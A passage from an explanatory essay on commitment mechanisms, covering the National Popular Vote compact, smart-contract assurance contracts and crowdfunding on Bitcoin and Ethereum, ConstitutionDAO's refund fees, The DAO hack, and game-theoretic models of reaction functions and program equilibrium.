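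This protects the remaining members, since none of them has to follow the new rule if too many others have left. It also gives individual states great power over the compact. If Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada joined and Arizona did not, the total would be 272 votes, and any member could end the compact by leaving before July 20, even Vermont or Delaware, which have three votes each. If all five joined, the total would be 283, and only the six members with 14 or more votes could end it alone.

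The formula for signatures applies here too, though the default is of a different kind. If members held exactly 270 electoral votes and officials in a state with ten defied the law after the election, the other members could deliver only 260. The winner of the national popular vote would need ten more from states outside the compact. A higher trigger would allow for some defections but would be harder to reach.

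### What courts could enforce

A state's promise under the compact is much harder to break than a Free Stater's. Everyone can see which legislatures have passed the law, and each governor must notify all the others when their state joins or leaves. State officials have a legal duty to follow the law as long as it stands. People can ask a court to enforce that duty, but no one could get a court order making a Free Stater move to New Hampshire.

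A signer who loses interest can default by doing nothing, whereas a state has to pass a repeal. The Massachusetts law of 2010 still counts, although many of the legislators who voted for it have presumably left. Some critics object to this. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative* (2019) notes that Congress usually gives constitutional amendments seven years to win ratification, while the compact has no time limit. The compact's campaign began in 2006, and after seven years only eight states and the District of Columbia had joined.

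No court has yet had to decide whether the compact binds its members. The Constitution forbids states to make compacts with one another without the consent of Congress, but since *Virginia v. Tennessee* in 1893, the Supreme Court has required consent only when an agreement increases the states' political power in a way that may encroach on federal supremacy.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the National Popular Vote agreement meets that description, or is even a compact in the constitutional sense. Akhil Amar, a law professor, argues that it isn't a compact, because it creates no new interstate body and each state only uses a power it already has. The Congressional Research Service thinks it more likely is one, because the states make reciprocal promises and can't withdraw freely. The limit on withdrawal makes the promises credible, but it also strengthens the case that the states need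 permission to make them.

It is less clear whether the agreement takes power from the federal government. Congress has no part in choosing electors, but the House of Representatives chooses the president if no candidate wins a majority of electoral votes, and the compact would make that almost impossible. The House has decided only two elections this way, and existing cases don't establish whether losing such a rarely used power is enough to require Congress's consent. Scholars also disagree about whether the compact unfairly weakens states that stay out, and whether the courts would treat that as a reason to require consent.

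National Popular Vote, the group campaigning for the compact, lists the claim that Congress must consent before the compact can take effect among the "myths" on its website. Its *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* argues that a state that tried to leave in November would fail, because an interstate compact is a contract and the Constitution bars states from impairing the obligations of contracts. That argument is strongest if the compact is valid. If a court ruled that the compact needed Congress's consent and Congress had not given it, a state might be free to return to its old rule for awarding electors after seeing the election result.

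The America First Policy Institute, which opposes the compact, predicts in *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* (2026) that severe legal challenges will follow as soon as the compact reaches its threshold. The courts might therefore have to settle the question during an election year, when each party knows which answer would help it.

### What 222 electoral votes reveal

Passing a law takes votes in a legislature and usually a governor's signature, so each enactment is better evidence of intention than a name on a web form. But it is weaker evidence than the word "law" suggests, because legislators in a state that joined when the total was 60 knew that their voters would not feel any effect for years. Those in the state that brings the total to 270 won't be able to count on that delay, so the first 222 electoral votes are little evidence of how hard the last 48 will be to get.

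The states that could supply the electoral votes the compact still needs also have more to lose by joining. Presidential candidates concentrate on closely divided states, and the compact would remove much of their reason to do so. The Congressional Research Service cites a count by National Popular Vote that in 2016 the candidates held 375 campaign events in 12 states, including 54 in Pennsylvania. Candidates mostly ignored California, so it had little of their attention to lose by joining.

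The enactments also do not show how a state would behave when the compact went against its voters. The America First Policy Institute points out that if the compact had been in force for Trump's most recent victory, every member state would have had to give him its electoral votes, although most are strongly Democratic. A legislature could have accepted that possibility in principle when it joined, but officials would face much greater pressure in the weeks after such an election, when their state's electors could decide who became president.

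## Crowdfunding run by smart contracts

Holding pledged money in escrow prevents the kind of default open to a Free Stater, who can lose interest and stay at home. A smart contract can provide the escrow without a company to run it. The contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger of accounts and payments that many independent computers keep and check together. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) recounts that the computer scientist Nick Szabo described the idea in 1994 and compared it to a vending machine. The machine releases the product when a customer puts in coins, so neither the customer nor the machine's owner has to wait for the other to act.

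### An assurance contract in code

The pseudocode below collects money for the footbridge that costs 300. Pseudocode follows the logic of a real program without its exact syntax. If the condition after "require" is false, the function stops and cancels whatever it has done so far.

```
goal     = 300
deadline = noon on 30 June
builder  = the builder's account
total    = 0
pledged  = an empty table of accounts and amounts
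paid     = false

deposit(backer, amount):
    require now < deadline
    take amount from backer
    add amount to pledged[backer]
    add amount to total

payout():
    require now >= deadline
    require total >= goal
    require paid == false
    paid = true
    send total to builder

refund(backer):
    require now >= deadline
    require total < goal
    owed = pledged[backer]
    pledged[backer] = 0
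    send owed to backer
```

Suppose that all ten residents pledge 30 in one village, and only nine do in another:

| | Ten residents pledge | Nine residents pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the deadline | 300 | 270 |
| Someone calls payout before noon | It stops at the deadline check | It stops at the deadline check |
| Someone calls payout after noon | The builder receives 300 | It stops, because 270 is less than 300 |
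| A resident calls refund after noon | It stops, because the total has reached the goal | She receives 30 |
| Someone repeats the call that worked | The second payout stops, because "paid" is now true | The second refund sends 0, because the table now lists 0 for that resident |

A contract on Ethereum runs only when it receives a transaction, so somebody has to call each function. A resident who never asks for her refund leaves her 30 in the contract.

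The builder can't take the money before the deadline or if the total is too low, and can't hold up a refund. But the contract doesn't protect backers after a successful campaign. Erik Chevalier's board game passed its goal, so this code would have sent him the backers' money just as Kickstarter did.

Code can also remove the need to trust an organiser to pay a refund bonus. The organiser deposits the bonus pool before the campaign opens, and the refund function adds each backer's share to their refund. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* puts the gas needed to calculate one backer's bonus at between 21 and a little over 400 units, depending on the formula. Any Ethereum transaction uses at least 21,000 units, so even the formula that uses the most gas would add only about 2% to that minimum.

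The people who add transactions to the ledger can exploit a campaign's deadline. They assemble transactions into batches called blocks, choosing which ones to include and in what order. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that these people can look at everyone else's waiting transactions and insert their own just before or after them. Suppose the footbridge campaign offers a 20% refund bonus and has raised only 150 when the last block before noon is due. The person assembling that block can leave out any deposits that would rescue the campaign, add a pledge of 100 and collect a bonus of 20, without the risk other speculators take of having to pay for a bridge they don't want.

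### Finding out whether the bridge exists

Gans analyses a buyer and a seller in different countries who can't rely on any court. If payment is due on delivery, the buyer may keep the goods and not pay. If she pays first, the seller may send something inferior. A smart contract prevents non-payment by holding the buyer's money in escrow and releasing it when the shipping company records a delivery, but the seller may still send worthless goods.

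His model separates the cost of finding something out from the cost of proving it to an outsider. Suppose a job costs a builder 40, the penalty for not doing it is 100, and proving that he did it costs him 20. The customer can check up on him at a cost of 8, and if she does, he must produce the proof or pay the penalty. He does the job only if she checks at least half the time, because the job costs him 40 and having done it saves him 80 (100 − 20) when she checks. Her checks then cost 4 on average, a tenth of the cost of the job. A blockchain could cut the cost of checking to almost nothing if the work leaves a digital record. But if proof costs more than 60, he won't do the job even if she always checks, and a blockchain doesn't make it cheaper to prove that a bridge is sound.

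Who has the proof also matters. If only the residents can prove that the bridge is finished, and doing so releases the last payment to the builder, they are better off withholding the proof. Gans concludes that someone who gains by showing the evidence must have it. Here, either the builder would need proof that he had finished, or the residents would need proof that he had not.

An oracle, which is a person or server, can report outside facts to a contract. In *Contract*, a page on the Bitcoin wiki, Hearn gives the example of an old man who wants his grandson to inherit his coins. He locks the coins so that spending them requires signatures from both the grandson and the oracle, which signs only once the man is dead. The footbridge contract could likewise require an engineer's signature before it pays. The residents would then have to trust the engineer instead of the builder. Gans points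 out that if a third party does all the checking, the contract saves little compared with ordinary escrow.

Several oracles are safer than one. If each of five engineers has a 10% chance of being wrong, and three must sign, the chance that a majority is wrong is less than 1%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which they won't be if all five rely on the same photograph or take money from the same builder. Hearn also suggests testing oracles regularly with questions whose answers are known, but says that nobody has worked out how to test one on an event that hasn't happened yet.

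Paying in stages limits how much a builder can take without doing the work. If he receives 90 at the start, 90 when the foundations are finished and 120 at the end, he can disappear at the start with only 90 of the 300. Someone still has to decide whether the foundations are finished. If the backers vote on it, they have a reason to vote honestly, because they want the rest of the bridge. They have less reason at the end, when they already have the bridge and could vote to take back the last 120.

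Angor, a funding system on Bitcoin, releases money on fixed dates instead, and investors can recover whatever the founder hasn't yet received, according to Damus. Investors can therefore leave a project when its founder stops working, but they can also leave one that is going well. If three of the ten residents took back their shares of the last payment, the builder would be 36 short, and the other seven might leave too if they expected this. The threshold would then have ensured enough money only for the first payment.

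Gans proposes a mechanism that needs no oracle. The buyer and the seller usually both know whether the product is good, so the mechanism sets payments that make lying expensive. In his example, a good product costs the seller $10, sells for $15 and is worth $30 to the buyer. A bad one costs $5 and is worth nothing. A buyer who complains can return the product without paying and receive $6 in compensation, unless the seller challenges her. If he does, she pays him a $6 fine and must either keep the product for $10 or return it and receive the $6 in compensation. If she returns it, he also pays a $12 fine to a third party.

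| | The buyer tells the truth | The buyer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Good product | She pays $15 and gains $15 | She complains, he challenges, and she keeps it for $16 in all, gaining $14 |
| Bad product | She complains, he doesn't challenge, and she gains $6 | She pays $15 for nothing |

The buyer does better by telling the truth in both rows. Challenging an honest complaint would cost the seller $12 instead of $6, so he doesn't challenge it. If he sent a bad product, he would lose $11 (the $5 it cost him plus $6 in compensation), whereas he could have made $5 on a good one. A smart contract suits this arrangement because both sides have to put money in escrow before they know whether there will be a dispute.

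Gans acknowledges that people may avoid a contract in which either side's mistake could cost them money. A footbridge raises further problems because nobody can send it back, the ten residents may disagree about whether it is good enough, and a builder who needs crowdfunding may have nothing to put in escrow.

### Pledges that are valid only together

On Bitcoin, backers can make an assurance contract without putting any money in escrow. A Bitcoin transaction lists inputs, which are the coins it spends, and outputs, which are the amounts it pays and to whom. The network rejects any transaction whose outputs exceed its inputs. Hearn's method turns that rule into a threshold:

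1. An organiser announces a goal of 1,000 coins and an address to receive them.
2. Each backer signs a transaction that spends her own coins, say 400, and pays 1,000 to that address. It is invalid on its own, so she can safely give it to the organiser.
3. She uses a type of signature that covers the output and her own coins but lets other people add inputs. If the organiser changes the amount or the address, her signature no longer works.
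4. The organiser merges the pledges. With 400 and 350 coins the transaction is still invalid. A third pledge of 250 makes it valid, and all three backers pay at the same moment.

If the campaign fails, nobody needs a refund because the coins never left the backers' wallets. But a backer can cancel her pledge at any time before the merger by spending the same coins on something else, so the pledge binds her less than a deposit in the footbridge contract would.

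The recipient can also make up any shortfall himself. This problem came up in an email exchange involving the Bitcoin developer Garzik, about a plan to pay miners, who assemble Bitcoin's blocks, through assurance contracts. If backers had pledged only 10 of the 50 coins required, a miner could add 40 of his own, pay all 50 to himself and come out 10 ahead. The builder could do the same with the footbridge contract by depositing the last 30 from a second account, because the code can confirm that 300 arrived but not that ten residents wanted the bridge.

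Hearn built the method into an application called Lighthouse. Backers had to install the program, search the internet for a project file and load it before they could send bitcoin, according to the news site Brave New Coin. A Lighthouse campaign for Bitsquare, a planned bitcoin exchange, raised 54 of the 120 bitcoin it sought from 55 supporters in 20 days, and two of them supplied about 40% of that (Bitsquare's *Crowdfunding campaign conclusion*). The team praised the technology and thought that a longer campaign might have reached more people. Some people had found the minimum pledge too high, but the team doubted that a lower one would have changed the outcome. It carried on with volunteers and eventually opened the exchange, which is now called Bisq. Vinumeris' *Lighthouse*, the program's code page, now carries a notice that the project is no longer maintained. Nobody seems to have published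 a count of Lighthouse campaigns.

The method did better on Bitcoin Cash, a network that split from Bitcoin in 2017, through a tool called Flipstarter. According to *Flipstarters on Bitcoin Cash*, 134 campaigns have succeeded and raised 15,546 BCH, the network's currency, an average of 116 BCH each. The list gives no total for failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. It may also miss some successes, because anyone can run a campaign on their own server. A volunteer who compiled the list by hand from social media and chat groups asked for help in *Anyone want to help keep flipstarter listing updated?*.

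Two rival teams that write the network's software ran campaigns with very different results. Bitcoin Cash Node's *BCHN flipstarted* (2020) announced that the team had reached its goal of 978 BCH with 12 days left. Bitcoin ABC asked for 1,000 BCH that year and received 7. Bitcoin ABC had supported a plan to pay developers out of miners' rewards, and some of Bitcoin Cash Node's donors attached messages objecting to this "tax". Both teams used the same funding rule, so the difference came from what people thought of them.

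Bitcoin Cash Node's donor list has 46 entries. The largest pledge supplied 38% of the money, and the largest four supplied 74%. If those donors had later voted on milestones in proportion to their gifts, the top two could have outvoted everyone else.

Part of the reason is technical. A Flipstarter transaction can hold about 600 pledges, according to the developers' discussion *P2SH assurance contract*, so a campaign for 1,000 BCH needs pledges that average at least 1.67 BCH. The smallest pledge on Bitcoin Cash Node's list was 0.96 BCH, worth more than $200 at the time. The developers therefore designed a contract that holds the money itself, as the footbridge contract does. Each backer gets a digital receipt, which she can return at any time to cancel her pledge, and anyone can trigger the refunds once a failed campaign has expired. FundMe.cash, which opened in mid-2024, uses a contract of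 this kind.

Neither version deals with fundraisers who fail to deliver. The Bitcoin Cash Podcast's *What is Flipstarter and why is it exciting?* warns new fundraisers that donors have become very wary of newcomers, because several took the money and then didn't finish the work. It advises them to build a reputation first and start with a small goal. Kickstarter creators with a bad record can similarly lose future backers.

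There seems to be no study, as of 2026, that compares funding thresholds in smart contracts with those on ordinary platforms. Kickstarter's 41% success rate can't be compared with Flipstarter's 134 successes, because the Flipstarter figure leaves out failed campaigns. Gitcoin's rounds also run on blockchains, but they divide a fixed pool among projects and have no threshold. A fair test would offer similar projects to similar people under both systems and then check what the creators delivered.

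### ConstitutionDAO and the price of a refund

ConstitutionDAO, the most famous campaign of this kind, tried to buy one of the first printed copies of the US Constitution. It was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that pools its money through smart contracts. Fortune (2021) reported that it began collecting ether, Ethereum's currency, in November 2021 and had nearly $3 million within hours. The auction house Sotheby's expected the document to sell for $15 million to $20 million.

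By the auction that Thursday, the group had raised about $47 million. It lost to the hedge fund manager Kenneth Griffin, who bid $43.2 million. The organisers stopped bidding because they thought a higher price would leave too little to insure, store and transport the document. There were 17,437 donors and the median gift was $206.26, according to the organisers' statement, reproduced in roboshima's *What a Constitutional(let)DAOn*.

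ConstitutionDAO let donors reclaim their money. They had received tokens in proportion to their gifts and could exchange every million tokens for one ether, minus network fees. The code could not detect who had won at Sotheby's, so the organisers, who had placed the bid themselves, also had to announce the loss and start the refunds, which opened a few days later.

The fees were a serious problem for small donors, because Ethereum charges for computation and a gift of $100 takes as much of it as a gift of $100,000. Donors spent about $867,000 on fees just to send their money (Blockworks' *ConstitutionDAO Will Shut Down After Raising $49M*), or about $50 each. Market Realist's *ConstitutionDAO Bidders Lost Millions in Fees Amid Failed Bid* put the cost of returning it at about $1.5 million. Divided equally among the donors, that comes to $86 each:

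| Gift | Left after a refund fee of $86 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 | 86% |
| $206 (the median) | $120 | 42% |
| $1,000 | $914 | 9% |
| $100,000 | $99,914 | 0.1% |

Actual fees varied from hour to hour with demand. Market Realist mentions a donor who paid $168 to recover $400. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes another who had spent $120, half of it on fees, and gave up the rest because he expected a second $60 fee to consume it.

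Even with the refund, the median donor, who gave $206, would have lost about $136 in fees for sending the money and getting it back. The refund was worthless to anyone who had given less than the fee for claiming it. The Defiant reported that many supporters complained on Twitter that fees had used up their small contributions, and that several people there said the organisers should have used a cheaper network. That would have solved the problem, since pledging to a Flipstarter costs almost nothing, according to the Bitcoin Cash Podcast.

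### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

The footbridge contract is about twenty lines long, and a mistake in their order could empty it. That happened in 2016 to The DAO, a much larger contract on Ethereum. The DAO was an investment fund without managers, in which people bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. It held about 11.5 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, for more than 18,000 people. *Flint for Safer Smart Contracts* (Schrans et al., 2019) gives a simplified version in which members join, propose payments and vote on them.

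Swapping the last two lines of the refund function would introduce the flaw. The contract would then send a backer her money before changing her entry in the table to 0. This is harmless if the backer is a person, but an account can also belong to another contract. That contract's code runs as soon as the money arrives and can call the refund function again. The table still lists 30, so the footbridge contract sends another 30, and the cycle repeats. In the village where nine people pledged, an attacker who had put in 30 could take all 270 in nine rounds.

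In June 2016 someone used a flaw of this type to take about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks, which gave others time to debate how to respond.

Some thought the payments should stand, because the project's terms gave the code priority over any description of it and the code had allowed every payment. They argued that if the community reversed one result it disliked, no contract on Ethereum would be final. Others replied that none of the investors had meant to agree to this, and that the network belonged to the people who ran it. The second group prevailed, and on 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker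 still had the money.

Gans notes in a footnote that such splits are possible and that they happen in public, so anyone can trace what changed. This makes it difficult to carry out a reversal in secret, but the people who run the network can still do so openly. A commitment in code is binding only as long as they keep using that version of the ledger. They changed it for a fund that held about 14% of all the ether in existence, but they would be unlikely to do the same for ten villagers who lost 300 to a bug.

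## Conditioning on pledged actions and conditioning on source code

The footbridge contract responds to one number, the total that the residents have pledged. A contract on the same blockchain could respond to far more than that, because anyone can read the code of the other contracts there. The difference lies in what goes into the condition. A pledge works out Ann's contribution from what the others contribute:

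Ann's contribution = f (Ben's contribution, Carla's contribution).

In program equilibrium, the input is the others' programs:

Ann's contribution = g (Ben's program, Carla's program).

There are few possible pledges that condition on other people's actions. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla can each contribute or not. Ben and Carla's actions can combine in four ways, and Ann's pledge sets her action for each, so she has 2⁴, or 16, possible pledges. The number of possible programs is unlimited, and Ann's program needs a response to every one that Ben and Carla might write.

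### Three pledges to contribute if both others do

Ann, Ben and Carla each hold 20 tokens, and each contributes all 20 or none. Every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the three.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each of the others ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | – |

All three pledge to contribute if both others do, and otherwise to keep their tokens. If everyone contributes, every condition holds. If no one contributes, no condition holds and no one owes anything. No other outcome is consistent. If Ann and Ben contributed without Carla, for example, both would be giving tokens they had pledged to keep. The pledges therefore allow two outcomes, worth 24 or 20 to each player, and don't determine which one happens. An organiser can choose between them by taking the largest consistent group, as the conditional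 contribution mechanisms do.

Some pledges can't all be kept, as when two shops each promise to undercut the other. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) assume that people whose pledges don't determine an outcome all get the worst payoff in the game.

Now suppose that Ben promises to contribute regardless of what the others do. With the largest-group rule, all three still contribute and end with 24, but Carla now has a reason to refuse. Before, her refusal would have released both of the others and left her with 20. Now it releases only Ann, and Carla ends with 28 because Ben's tokens are still in the project. Ann's pledge can't take account of this change, because its input is "Ben contributes" whether or not his promise is conditional.

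Ann's program could check whether Ben's would stop contributing if Carla refused, and contribute only if it would. Ben would then have a reason to make his contribution conditional, which would protect the agreement. But Ann could use the same check to find someone to exploit. Her program could keep her tokens whenever Ben's contributes unconditionally, which would earn her 28 instead of 24, and still cooperate if Ben's would retaliate. Under the largest-group rule, no pledge can both exploit an unconditional contributor and cooperate with one who would retaliate.

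### Reaction-function games

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025, revised January 2026) calls such a pledge a reaction function and studies games in which every player submits one. An outcome can occur only if it is a fixed point, or consistent outcome, of the submitted functions. If there are several fixed points, each player judges the set of functions by the fixed point they like best. If there are none, the result counts as worse than every possible outcome.

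In a reaction-function equilibrium, no player gains by submitting a different function. One fixed point must also be at least as good for everyone as all the others, so that the players agree about which outcome to expect. The three conditional pledges meet this second condition because everybody prefers 24 to 20. They fail it if Ben contributes unconditionally, because the outcome in which only he contributes is then also a fixed point, and Ann and Carla both prefer it to the one in which everybody contributes.

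Such an equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players and actions, even if nobody randomises. The proof puts the players in order, and each responds only to earlier players. Nobody's action can then depend on itself, and the players can find their best responses by reasoning backwards from the last player.

With two players, reaction functions can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. Tennenholtz's programs reach the same outcomes when nobody randomises, so two people in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate without reading each other's code. Each can promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that no other pair of reaction functions supports cooperation.

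With four or more players, the theory allows too much, because any outcome can be an equilibrium, including one in which Ann gives everything and the others give nothing. In the proof, the players sit in a ring and each has a part in the chosen outcome. Each promises to play that part, except when the neighbour on one side is playing theirs and the neighbour on the other side is not. In any other outcome, at least two players would be breaking their own promises. A player can change only her own promise, so at least one other would still be broken. Changing it therefore gets her either the chosen outcome or no outcome, which the model treats as the worst result.

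This matters less if the pledges are deposits in a smart contract. A contract that finds no fixed point could return the money, leaving each player with the original 20 tokens. Ann could then promise to keep her tokens whatever happens and end with at least 20 whether or not a fixed point existed, so no equilibrium could leave her with 8. Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe their ranking as a convention, and it suits bargaining in which everybody prefers any deal to none.

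They narrow the possibilities by looking for "safe" reaction functions. A function is safe if each of its responses leaves its owner with at least the amount she could guarantee alone, which is 20 in this game. "I contribute if both others do" is safe, but "I contribute if at least one other does" is not, because Ann could end with 16. When playing safe is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game, as keeping the tokens is here, safe reaction functions also have a Pareto-efficient equilibrium. Some other games have no safe equilibrium.

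### Matching the average and matching the minimum

For public goods games, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend contributing the average of what the others give, rounded down. They require that, whenever the others all follow the same rule, a player does at least as well with the recommended rule as by adopting theirs. They also require the rule to depend only on the others' total contribution, since nothing else about their contributions affects the player's payoff. The only rules that meet both requirements match the average, and they differ only in how they round it.

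The rounding matters in the four-player game from Zurich. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla round up and Dev always gives 18. Each of the three sees an average of 19.3 and gives 20, so Dev ends with 2 + 0.4 × 78 = 33.2, more than the 32 he would get by giving 20. If they round down, they can't keep giving more than 18, and he ends with 30.8. If he gives nothing, so do they. Everyone can still give 20 under either rule, because an average of exactly 20 needs no rounding.

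Dev could still free-ride if the others' promises only protected them from losses. A player can give up to twice the others' average without losing tokens. If the others average 6 and she gives 12, she ends with 8 + 0.4 × 30 = 20, the amount she started with. Ann, Ben and Carla could therefore each promise to give twice the others' average, up to 20 tokens, without risking a loss. But they would each still give 20 if Dev gave nothing, and he would end with 44 tokens while they each ended with 24.

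Gudmundsson and Hougaard also simulated the Zurich game. Each of 100 runs began with 500 pure free-riding rules, and altered copies of the most successful rules gradually replaced the least successful. After 15 billion games in all, the surviving rules came close to rounding down the average when the others gave a lot. However, the simulation used the highest fixed point in every game, so it assumed the players had already solved the problem of choosing between a good outcome and a bad one.

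In a weakest-link game, everyone's benefit depends on the smallest contribution. Suppose four households each build a section of a flood bank up to 6 feet high. Each foot a household builds costs it 1, and each foot of the lowest section is worth 2 to every household. If all build to 6, each gains 12 − 6 = 6. A household that builds to 6 while a neighbour stops at 1 loses 4. Nobody can free-ride, because a household that builds a lower section also floods itself, but each may hold back for fear that another will. Gudmundsson and Hougaard cite a 1990 experiment with equivalent payoffs in which the participants failed to coordinate.

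A promise to match the lowest of the others removes this fear, since a household that makes it never builds higher than the bank's lowest point. When everyone makes the promise, 6 feet is a fixed point, but so is every lower height. If a foot of protection is worth less than 1.2 to each household, no other reaction function does better than this one against neighbours who promise to build more when others build more. A selfish household would also match the minimum if it could see the others' sections first, so the commitment only has to remove the uncertainty about what they will build. In a public goods game, it also has to overcome the temptation to free-ride.

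In practice, each player would deploy a contract containing a reaction function and a deposit. A second contract would collect the functions, find a fixed point and transfer the money. If every function rises or stays level as others give more, the second contract can start with everyone giving the maximum and apply the functions repeatedly until nothing changes, which leads to the highest fixed point. Two players who write the same rule in different code can still cooperate, because the contract compares the amounts they give, not their code.

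### Devices that respond to other devices

Kalai and colleagues study commitment devices that respond to one another rather than to actions. In one of their examples, a divorce has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate.

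Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, the lawyers don't have to be identical. They only need to recognise each other's type, but the difficulty is then deciding who counts as flexible. For the shop advertisements, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper or some legal body should reject any advertisement that doesn't lead to a definite price.

A spouse can also go without a lawyer, and the other side's lawyer can't tell in advance whether that spouse will cooperate. This keeps commitment voluntary, but it doesn't protect a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer, because a flexible lawyer in the example is aggressive towards any unrepresented spouse.

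Devices can also let players share an indivisible prize. Suppose two players can each fight for it or give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Reaction functions can support only the outcome in which both fight, because in every other outcome someone gets less than the 2 they could guarantee by fighting. Programs that randomize independently can do a little better. If each fights with probability 5/8, both average 3.125.

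Kalai and colleagues get each player an average of 5 by having the devices run a lottery. In a simple version, each player submits a sealed 1 or 2. If the numbers match, Ann fights and Ben gives way; otherwise Ben fights and Ann gives way. A player who chooses at random has an even chance of either outcome whatever the other player does, so neither has to trust anyone else to toss a coin. If they don't both agree to the lottery, they both fight. The same method works with more than two players if the others can coordinate to punish anyone who deviates.

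### Contracts that respond to contracts

On a blockchain, people deploy their contracts one after another. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents this with a game tree, a diagram in which each fork is a player's choice. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of her own branches, and the other players know she can no longer take them.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a well. Ben can pay Ann 10 or refuse, and Ann can then block the well, which would cost each of them 50. Ann would never choose to block it when the time came, so Ben can safely refuse. A contract that blocks the well unless he pays changes his mind:

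| Who can deploy a contract | What the contracts do | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
| Ann | Hers blocks the well unless Ben pays | 10 | −10 |
| Ben, then Ann | His rules out paying, so a threat would be useless | 0 | 0 |
| Ann, then Ben | Hers also blocks the well if his rules out paying | 10 | −10 |

A single contract gives its owner the advantage of a Stackelberg leader, named after the economist who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits before its rival chooses. With two contracts, the leader can commit to a different response to each contract the follower might deploy, and the outcome is called a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because the leader can always deploy an empty contract.

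Two contracts can also produce cooperation, though on terms set by the player who commits first. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 20 tokens in a linear game where every contributed token returns 0.75 tokens to each of them. If both contribute everything, both end with 30. If only Ann has a contract, she can only bind herself to a fixed contribution, and Ben's best response is to keep his tokens. If Ben can deploy one too, Ann's contract can contribute 7 tokens if his contributes 20, and nothing otherwise. Ben accepts because he ends with 0.75 × 27 = 20.25 tokens, slightly more than the 20 he would have without a deal. Ann ends with 33.25. Together they have 53.5 tokens instead of 60, and Ann gets nearly all the gain because she committed first. In program equilibrium, everyone submits a program at once, so nobody has this advantage.

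It can be very hard to work out which contract to deploy. A player with 20 yes-or-no decisions can leave each one open or rule out either answer, which allows up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give these results for finding the equilibrium:

| What the players can see | Contracts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier move | One or two | Quick, with steps in proportion to the tree's size times its number of endings |
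| Every earlier move | Three | NP-complete, they conjecture |
| Every earlier move | No limit | PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still |
| Only some earlier moves | One | NP-complete |
| Only some earlier moves | More than one | Harder, they expect, with each contract added |

The difficulty grows because Ann has to find a contract that works for her whatever contract Ben chooses, given that Carla will choose hers in response to both. These are worst cases. Reaction functions that rise with others' contributions avoid them, because a computer can find the highest fixed point by applying the functions repeatedly. That procedure only carries out the promises, though, and doesn't identify which promise would serve Ann best.

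### Weak points in working devices

The theory takes the order of deployment as given, but on a real blockchain people compete over it, and those who assemble the blocks decide it. Sun and colleagues point out that whoever runs a commitment device can simulate everyone else's commitments as often as they like before acting. They compare this to an auctioneer who sees the bids in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the top bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 60. They also expect AI agents to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding the network so that other agents' commitments don't arrive.

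A commitment can also fail because someone gives its program false input. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two cars approach a crossing and follow a shared signal. Suppose their programs are identical, and the signal tells one car to stop and the other to proceed with caution. The cautious car's owner gets a payoff of 6, but would get 7 if the car drove fast. The owner can gain the extra 1 by tampering with the car's sensor so that it reads "caution" as "fast". The two programs are still identical, but the car behaves differently because its input has changed.

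Users also need to know that a device is running the intended code. One solution is to attach a cryptographic proof to each result. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs could handle neural networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. A more common approach, which takes less computation, is to watch for cheating and penalise it afterwards. This fails when a single violation can earn more than the penalty. In April 2023, someone exploited this kind of imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

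### Letting others read the code

Conditioning on code requires people to reveal their code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns may be impractical. A company that showed a rival its negotiating program would also reveal the highest price it was willing to pay. It could instead ask a mediator to inspect the program, but Sun and colleagues note that the mediator could take a bribe to misreport it, and no single participant could prove that the mediator had done so.

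DiGiovanni and Clifton show how this exposure can prevent an agreement. Two countries dispute some territory, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. If the army is strong, both would do better to divide the territory than to fight, so the strong country would like to let inspectors in to prove its strength. But the inspectors would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose the other country gains 10 from a surprise attack on the weak site and loses 20 from an attack on the wrong one. If it had to guess, it would lose 5 on average, so it wouldn't attack without the inspection. After the inspection, it could be sure of gaining 10. The strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two go to war.

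DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional as well. Each side's device reveals that side's private information only to a device that is committed to the agreed deal. This can support any efficient agreement that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. The simplest version works only between the exact devices named in the agreement, so they also designed programs that respond to what the other programs do.

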